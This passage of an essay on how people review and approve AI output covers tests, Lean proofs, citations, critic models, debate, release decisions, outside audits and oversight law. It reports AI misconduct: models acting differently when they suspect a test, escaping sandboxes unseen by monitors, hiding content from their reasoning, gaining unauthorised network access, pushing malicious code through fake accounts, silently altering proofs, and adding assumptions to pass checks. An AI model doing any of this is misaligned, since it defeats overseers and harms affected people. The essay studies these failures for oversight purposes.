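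The volunteers always saw correct statements, but software in real use would sometimes miss a violation. Hossain and colleagues tested their software on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and answered "unknown" for six because the record was incomplete. An "unknown" shows a gap that a reviewer could otherwise mistake for safety, but when parts of the record were missing and every "unknown" was blocked, the agent finished only 76.7% of its harmless tasks.

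A clear but wrong statement of the consequence could also mislead people. Hossain and colleagues want a further study to measure how many faulty statements reviewers catch.

### Tests

A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Reviewers can read the outcome quickly, and that outcome depends on what the code does. But a pass doesn't show what the test left out, and the agent may have written the test.

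Suppose that 100 of 1,000 code changes are unsound, and that a test passes 95% of sound changes and 20% of unsound ones.

| | Sound changes remaining | Unsound changes remaining | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Passed one test | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |
| Also passed an independent test that is equally good | 812 | 4 | 0.5% |
| Also passed a test with half the same blind spots | 812 | 12 | 1.5% |
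| Also passed a test that always agrees with the first | 855 | 20 | 2.3% |

Two tests can give the same wrong result because they are based on the same misunderstanding. Suppose a shop wants free delivery for orders over £100, but the agent reads this as £100 or more. Its code will charge nothing for delivery on an order of exactly £100. Tests based on the same reading will pass, however many are run.

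In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept faulty programs whose faults were not too obvious. When the models wrote tests after the faulty code, the tests exposed 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the models worked from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

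Even if every sound program passed, a sound program would be only 1.16 times as likely as a faulty one to pass tests written after the code (a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.86), and 1.33 times as likely to pass the others. Konstantinou and colleagues chose hard faults, and most of the models were small, so ordinary tests may do better. Their result still shows that separating the tests from the code improves the tests, but not enough to make them good.

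*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gives the example of a text-comparison function that used the wrong built-in comparison. A model given the function wrote a test that required the faulty behaviour, as if it were intended.

Human-written tests aren't necessarily better than a model's. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), tests that a model wrote with relevant project information detected 69% of 29 real past bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 17.2%. The comparison probably favours the model, because when existing tests catch a bug, developers tend to fix it before anyone records it. Even so, a reviewer should care more about whether tests follow from the original request than about who wrote them.

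The reviewer also needs to know that the tests ran on the code under review. Jarmak's scheme ties each result to a version of the code, a version of the tests and the environment in which they ran. If an agent edited its code after the tests passed, that result would not be valid for the new version.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof covers every case its statement describes. People and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language. A small program called the kernel checks whether each proof establishes its statement, so a reviewer can accept a proof without trusting whoever wrote it or reading most of it.

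In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

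People still had to judge that statement, but it was far shorter than the proof. Similarly, *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything needed to state its main theorems, apart from what Mathlib provides, into 170 lines. Those lines make up less than a hundredth of the project, and an expert can read them in an afternoon.

Checkers can have bugs, so their independence matters just as it does for tests. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on flaws in its kernel, and AI agents are good at finding such flaws. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Two of them use the same checking method but different compilers, and de Moura, Lean's creator, considers it very unlikely that both compilers have the same bug. Running another checker can also be quick. Sutherland (2026) recorded in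 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written kernel checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

Lean does not check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove. According to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a statement may assume a condition that nothing can satisfy, from which anything follows, or it may claim less than the mathematician intended. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning without an error message. In a project described in *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), an agent wrote 12 to the power 1/7. Lean read 1/7 as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression equalled 1.

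*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li et al., 2026) measured how often AI systems prove the wrong statement. Its agents translated 20 research papers on optimisation into Lean, and every project passed Lean's checks with no step left unproved. Four experts, two per paper, then compared 494 statements with the originals and found that 21 (4.3%) did not match. All 21 came from seven papers, and in one of those papers a quarter of the statements did not match.

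Every statement had passed Lean, so passing had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence that a statement matched its paper. A model had compared each statement with the paper before the proving began. But after repeated failures, the agents could add assumptions they believed were missing, and in one of the bad cases they assumed key facts they should have derived.

Status labels can also overstate what was proved. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects on faster ways to multiply whole numbers. Five were labelled "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim, while the other two covered special cases. A single auditor made these judgements, and a second might have classified the projects differently.

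In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many accompanied by Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, warns that in many cases nobody had systematically made the further checks that AI-written code needs. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes from the post, about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw it attached to a paper could easily have assumed so.

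Even when a theorem is correct, the written argument beside it may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result.

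Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives, while the closest version in Lean requires five. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that someone approving the paper still has to read it.

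That person also has to know which theorem is being proved. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) specifies that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as one official version of the problem allows. Someone who hears only that AI has solved Navier–Stokes may think the proof covers a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

### Sources and quotations

Few claims outside mathematics have proofs, so reviewers often rely on cited sources. The system usually didn't write these sources, but it chose them and described their contents.

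Software can easily check whether a source exists and contains the quoted words by finding the document and searching its text. The reviewer then has to decide whether the passage supports the claim. A report might cite a drug trial as proof that a drug prevents heart attacks when the quoted sentence is about one small group of patients, or a hope for future trials. The reviewer would have to read the surrounding paragraphs to notice. In Wen's reading experiment, a text search would have exposed the invented quotations, but not the genuine ones chosen to fit the claim.

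Checking a citation is much faster when it links to the exact paragraph rather than to a 60-page document. A reviewer who lacks time to check every citation can take a random sample. If four of 40 citations are bad, checking ten at random gives a 70% chance of finding at least one. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because a system that chose the ten could pick the citations most likely to pass.

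Several sources may offer little more evidence than one if, for example, they are news stories that repeat the same press release. A source can also be wrong. A list of citations doesn't show what the system found but left out, so the reviewer can look for omissions by running their own search, worded to find evidence against the claim.

### Criticism by a second model

A second model can list the faults it finds in the work. The critique is also a model's claim, so it helps most when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a line of code or an input that makes a program fail.

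In 2024, OpenAI trained critic models to find mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. The critics caught more of the deliberately inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these false problems than the critic did alone.

Newer models still make both kinds of mistake. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an experiment in which models judged whether Lean statements matched the papers they came from. Of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted as full matches, 17.9% were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements, but it recognised only 52.4% of the true matches. A reviewer could therefore rely heavily on GPT-6 Sol's approval but very little on its refusal, and would need to check Gemini's approvals further.

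Critics may also miss the same faults as the model they check. *M2F* (2026) describes another system for translating mathematics into Lean. Because of this risk, the system uses model reviewers only to sort statements and leaves the final check of their meaning to a human expert.

*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses ordinary software to determine whether a proof is complete and a language model only to judge whether the statement matches the paper. The model may wrongly accept a distorted statement, but it can't make an unproved result count as proved. Designers of other approval systems could likewise give a model only the questions that ordinary software can't answer.

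### Debate between models

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a person or a weaker model decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems more capable than their judges. They expected refuting a lie to be easier than telling one convincingly.

Whether debate helps judges has depended on what the debaters know. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that without such a text, debate hasn't consistently beaten letting judges answer directly. Debaters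 who have no such text may have only arguments to offer the judge, rather than new facts.

Carro and colleagues then ran experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported early research. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy that argued for one of the statements, which could be the true or the false one.

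Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who heard from a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. The improvement within the debate group is firmer evidence than the comparison between groups, because the groups started at different levels and the 8.8-point gap between their final scores is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 15 points by a rough calculation.

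Even after a debate, these judges picked the true statement only 57.6% of the time, a little better than guessing. When several people's separate choices were combined, with more weight for those who felt surer, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss their answers after the debate did not improve accuracy. Choices made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but these made up only 28% of all choices.

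Debate sometimes reduced accuracy when language models replaced the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also cite a study that trained debaters against a weaker model judge. The debaters improved the judge's accuracy in mathematics but also learned to exploit its mistakes.

A reviewer's existing beliefs can limit how much a debate helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. They were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser, but the benefit was greatest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus. Sceptics did about equally well with either.

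### When no answer can be checked

The farming analysts could not have used any of this evidence to decide whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of cost. Both measures were defensible, so neither would fail a test, and no source would show which to use.

Evidence can still show how much depends on the choice. The analysts had four decisions with two options each, which makes 16 possible versions of the analysis. Suppose an agent ran all 16 and software tabulated the results. If 15 put the service's benefit above the board's threshold, the choices would hardly matter. If only eight did, the recommendation would depend on what the board meant by productivity. A simple count could mislead, though, because some versions may suit the question better than others.

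Choosing which alternatives to test can influence the outcome as much as selecting the evidence. An agent biased toward expanding the service could vary only the decisions that made little difference, and the near-identical results would look reassuring. So the analyst or the board should decide which choices to vary before seeing any results, and perhaps ask someone who hasn't used the agent to add to the list.

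A reviewer who approves the final recommendation should record which versions they saw and why they preferred one. The board could then choose differently if it cared more about cost than land.

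## Approving a whole model for release

A board can read the analysis it approves, but managers who approve a model for release must infer how it will behave in use from a sample of its behaviour under test. That inference has four premises:

- The tests cover the dangers that matter.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in use.
- The approver sees all the results that bear on the decision.
- The approver is free to say no.

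A model can pass honestly run, fully reported tests and still be dangerous if the tests measured the wrong things. If managers have already promised the model to customers by a set date, they may approve it whatever the results are.

### What the tests cover

Detecting rare dangerous behavior takes a great many tests. If a model does nothing dangerous in 3,000 runs, its true rate of dangerous acts could still be one in 1,000 runs, because a model with that rate has about a one in 20 chance of completing 3,000 runs without one. If people use the model ten million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 dangerous acts a day.

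Tests also become less informative as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for security specialists, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated. Strong models score near the top, so the tests can't show how much further their abilities go.

The tested model may also differ from the product people use. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, pointed out that testing a model alone may miss the effect of the software around it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With better software, a weaker model can outperform a stronger one. Managers may therefore approve a model based on tests that poorly predict how an agent later built from it will behave.

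Outside testing before a release can be brief. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. The assessment relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access.

### Models that suspect a test

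Test awareness means that a model recognises, or at least suspects, that it is being tested. It threatens the second premise because such a model may behave better than it otherwise would, as restaurant staff might if they knew an inspector was coming.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had found such suspicions more often in this model's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and had said this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had listed as a limitation that test awareness might be more common than the company believed.

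The 96% figure means that AISI had very few runs in which the model gave no sign of suspecting a test. It doesn't show that the model was sure, or that its suspicion changed its behavior. It also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, since it might suspect a test just as often in real use.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of risky situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it suspects one. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 96% of tests.

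| How often it suspects a test in real use | Dangerous behaviour in tests | Dangerous behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.2% | 4.75% |

The test results are the same in every row, so they can't tell the approver which row applies.

Test awareness also makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety. This model would pass 100 tests in a row 82% of the time. If a safe model always passes, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 in favour of safety. If the model never suspected a test, it would pass all 100 only 0.6% of the time, and the ratio would be about 170. Running 1,000 tests on the suspicious model raises its ratio to 7.4, so more testing helps, but slowly. A model that suspected every test would pass any number of them.

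A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes it is in a simulation may be less careful than it would be in real use, and its test results would then make it look more dangerous than it is.

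To find out whether a model behaves better or worse when it suspects it is being evaluated, researchers have to change how suspicious it is and see whether its behaviour changes. Without such an experiment, experts can explain the same results differently. After an agent running Mythos 5 pressed an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. Better training should make the newer models safer in use as well, but they may be no safer if the improvement came from awareness.

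A model may know it is being tested without mentioning it. Researchers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, citing AISI's study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often they do this without being told to.

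AISI found that monitoring is also becoming less effective at catching bad behaviour, which matters to managers who might rely on it to release a model despite doubting the tests. It asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments for running programs, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

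### METR's review of the August report

People outside Anthropic depend on what it chooses to report. Its 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In one section, Anthropic argues that the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) is low in high-stakes settings. It had called this risk very low in its previous report. Part of its argument is that severe and pervasive misalignment that it failed to detect is very unlikely.

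Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

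A reviewer who has only a report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion, but can't discover a result that the company left out or never knew about. Anthropic's report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had earlier failed to notice. The company's first search for the hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Staff found the fourth only after coming across a set of missed transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe. An outsider who read the company's first account in July could not have known that a case was missing.

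A company's power to veto publication need not weaken a favourable review as evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a reviewer would write a favourable review 90% of the time if the risk is low and 30% of the time if it is high. A published favourable review then has a likelihood ratio of 3, with or without a veto, as long as the veto doesn't change what the reviewer writes. But suppose the company hires three such reviewers, whose mistakes are unrelated, and publishes only one favourable review. The ratio then falls to about 1.5, because at least one of the three will be favourable 99.9% of the time if the risk is low and 65.7% of the time if it is high.

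The ratio also falls if reviewers soften their conclusions to get the company's permission to publish. METR's published criticism is some evidence that it didn't soften its conclusions, though outsiders can't see what it may have decided not to write. The company's veto also means that the absence of bad reviews isn't reassuring.

A reviewer may agree with a company's conclusion but find its evidence inadequate. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Among other problems, a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and the report had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Someone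 who heard only that METR had agreed would probably overestimate the quality of the report.

### More access and no veto

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes, six METR staff have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

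METR published two results of a high-access assessment on November 5. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. This disagreement became public even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

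The evidence behind METR's conclusions is harder to judge. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. Much of it had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four AI companies, could state that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Such statements let readers see how much of a verdict they have to take on trust, though they don't restore the missing evidence.

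In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. If OpenAI releases the model during a delay, any warning will be published after people have started using it.

| Arrangement | What the assessors could see | Company's control over publication | What a favourable review supports |
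|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review | Anthropic's internal report | Veto and redaction, neither used | The conclusion is credible if the report is accurate and complete |
| METR's November assessment | Extensive non-public data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Outsiders who looked behind the report agree, mostly on evidence the public can't check |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | No veto, redaction in set categories | People with a real chance of finding contrary evidence did not find enough to change the conclusion |
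| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever the agreed scope includes | Redaction and requests for delay | The assessors are satisfied within that scope, which readers need to know |

### Is limited outside review better than none?

The case for limited review is that it has already revealed things the public would otherwise not have known. The fourth hacking incident came to light because Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR, and METR told the public that a warning threshold had plausibly been crossed. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to safety is too commercially sensitive or too useful to malicious people to publish, so outsiders with deep access have to examine it for the public.

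Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. On this view, presenting METR as a check gives the public more assurance than the arrangement justifies.

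Both sides can be right because they are judging different uses of a review. METR's work gives outsiders more evidence than Anthropic's report alone, even if its staff have friends at the company. But the terms don't let METR stop a release, so its favourable review isn't a second approval. Its November verdict on the models of July 15 also came too late to affect any decision made in July. The fourth premise therefore still depends on Anthropic's managers, who have a commercial interest in approving releases.

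Outside review could do harm if customers or officials drop their own checks because they think METR has approved the model. Firmer terms would reduce that risk. Gyges's objection about revocable authority would be much weaker if someone other than the company guaranteed the assessors' access. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could help pay for such assessors, secure their access and keep them independent.

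## Responsibility, and what the law calls meaningful review

One purpose of approval is to make someone answerable for a decision. METR can criticise Anthropic's decision to release a model, for example, but Anthropic's managers have to answer for it. Organisations also use approval to catch errors, or to make sure a human considers the case of a person affected by a decision. An approval can serve one of these purposes without serving the others.

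### Three purposes of approval

Suppose a welfare agency's AI system recommends stopping a claimant's benefit. An official checks the payment records, finds that the system counted one month's wages twice, and rejects the recommendation. But if the official is anonymous and never heard from the claimant, the claimant still has nobody to hold to account and no chance to explain anything.

At another agency, a director signs all 400 of the day's refusals at once. The director is answerable for all of them but may not have caught any errors. Elsewhere, a caseworker meets each claimant and hears about the illness behind a missed appointment before deciding. These claimants get a human decision, but the caseworker may be wrong more often than the system. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that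 judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The automated check in Claude Code stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But suppliers whose invoices went astray can't hold an automated check to account or ask it to consider their side.

The likelihood ratio of approval measures only how well a review catches errors. A low ratio isn't a reason to reject a signature meant to make someone answerable, as long as nobody treats the signature as evidence that the work is sound.

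### Does approving make the reviewer responsible?

The usual argument for holding reviewers responsible is that they could have known the item was unsound, could have refused it, and had the time and skill to judge it. Medicine already applies a similar argument. According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, physicians who use AI as decision support might be held responsible because they make the final decision and are expected to verify the AI's output. Hospitals that deploy untested tools or fail to train their staff may share the liability, and so may developers of flawed systems.

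"Could have known" can mean that the reviewer was able to find the fact, or that they had a reason to look for it. In the invoice case, the user could have opened report.csv, but nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. If being able to find a fact were enough, reviewers would be responsible for almost everything, since people can find most facts once they know where to look. It is fairer to ask what a careful person would have checked, given what the screen showed and what they knew about such systems. A user whose employer had warned about planted instructions would have less of an excuse. The lenders in Chan's experiment had hardly any excuse, because when their bonuses depended on repayment, they avoided explanations that could have revealed discrimination.

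Reviewers can nearly always refuse a given item, but doing so may count against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists, among its conditions for real oversight, that reviewers with a target for the number of cases completed can override the system without harming their careers. A reviewer who has to finish 60 cases an hour can refuse any one of them, but perhaps not every case that should be refused.

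Time is often short as well. Reviewing 300 requests would take three and a quarter hours at the median pace of the people who saw the full log in Hossain's experiment. The better the system is, the less likely the reviewer is to have the skill the argument assumes. Green applies to algorithms Bainbridge's warning about monitoring a superior machine, and argues that evaluating a prediction is harder than making one's own.

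If one of the premises fails, the reviewer may still be responsible for something else. Someone who knows they can't judge an item and approves it anyway lets others believe that somebody has judged it. They should answer for that false assurance, even if they couldn't have found the fault, and so should a manager who told them to approve it.

Philosophers have tried to specify when a person is responsible for a machine's behaviour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means the system's behaviour responds to the person's reasons. Tracing means the behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it. The invoice transfer didn't respond to the user's reasons, since the user wanted the auditor to receive only totals. The user also didn't understand what the file contained. Someone at the company that built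 the agent probably understood that planted text could redirect it, and could have changed what the prompt displayed. Tracing may therefore lead to that person before the user.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology and the people behind it. Elish stresses that this can happen without anyone intending it.

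One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Staff had mistakenly left a valve closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed its position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse.

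The full tank was unreliable evidence, because it looked the same whether or not the reactor had enough cooling. Yet within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed, but she objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had cut corners on valve tests, and the regulators who had paid little attention to maintenance.

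Green describes a more recent dispute over a wrongful arrest in Detroit. Police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for not following a proper process. The police chief agreed, saying on television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible than the officers, because they had introduced a system known to be inaccurate on Black faces to a largely Black city.

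The chief said the system was wrong 96% of the time. If that is the share of wrong matches, the odds that a given match is right are 1 to 24. An investigator would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24 to make the match as likely to be right as wrong, and 216 to be 90% sure. Approval by Reviewer B from the earlier example, which has a ratio of 4.5, would raise the chance from 4% to only about 16%. The detective could have looked for independent evidence and deserves some blame for not doing so. But a department that sends its officers matches of this quality should expect even careful officers to let some wrong ones through. In a 2024 settlement with the man, Robert Williams, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

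Defenders of named approval reply that nobody will take care over a decision they don't have to answer for. Green himself cites research in which automation weakened operators' sense of responsibility. The reply also fits the earlier rule that a reviewer will check an item if q × h × L > c. Blame makes checking more worthwhile by raising L, the reviewer's own loss from approving something unsound.

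But L is multiplied by h, the chance that a check would expose the fault. If the evidence available to the reviewer can't reveal the fault, h is zero and no amount of blame makes a check worthwhile. Blame can still change whether the reviewer approves requests, but it can't help them separate sound requests from unsound ones. Suppose 2% of requests are unsound, the reviewer can't tell them from the rest, and a needless refusal carries a loss of 1 for the reviewer. The average loss is then 0.02 × L from approving a request and 0.98 from refusing it, so the reviewer will approve everything if L is below 49 and refuse everything if it is above.

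So the reply is right about faults that reviewers can find. For faults they can't find, the person who decides what reviewers see has to be answerable, because only that person can raise h. Even for visible faults, the effect of higher stakes is uncertain. In the experiment on companies' emissions figures, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, although the threat of blame may work differently from a reward.

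### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna covered for that diagnosis, and doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches. Patients in California sued in July 2023, alleging that the software had replaced the individual medical review they were entitled to.

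Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said the software was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that checked billing codes for common, low-cost procedures and helped doctors get paid faster. Cigna also said the check took place after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care.

The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of the 300,000 claims they refused, or 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours. They may have spent longer on a few claims, but they can't have opened most of the patients' files.

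Cigna's answer defends the software better than it defends the signatures. If a mismatch between codes is enough to settle a claim, a doctor's signature adds nothing, and Cigna could have told patients that no doctor had looked. But the doctor has to see the medical record when the claim depends on whether the patient needed the test. The signatures may have made the doctors answerable for a list that others could have written, but they did little to catch errors and didn't give patients a doctor's decision on their own case.

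### What European and British law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mainly protects the affected person's interest in having a human make the decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, express their own view and contest the outcome.

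Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and only seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Read literally, a rule against solely automated decisions can be satisfied by having someone click a button, which gives organisations a reason to add that step. A right to human intervention after the decision also relies on those affected to notice the harm and complain.

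Regulators have tried to close the loophole through guidance. A working party of EU data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) added that Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely rubber-stamped. Both expect reviewers to have the competence and authority to overrule the system, and to weigh its recommendation alongside all the other available information.

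According to Green, the guidance also warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. The rate of agreement is a poor test, because careful reviewers of a good system will also almost always agree with it, while someone who overrules one case in ten at random would look independent.

In its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The score can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a bank employee signs the refusal.

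Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the article would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise draft described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition and clarified that a company could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states settled their position in October 2026 but the European Parliament had not. The existing text therefore still applies.

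The EU's AI Act deals more directly with catching errors. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. But awareness may not help much. Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify.

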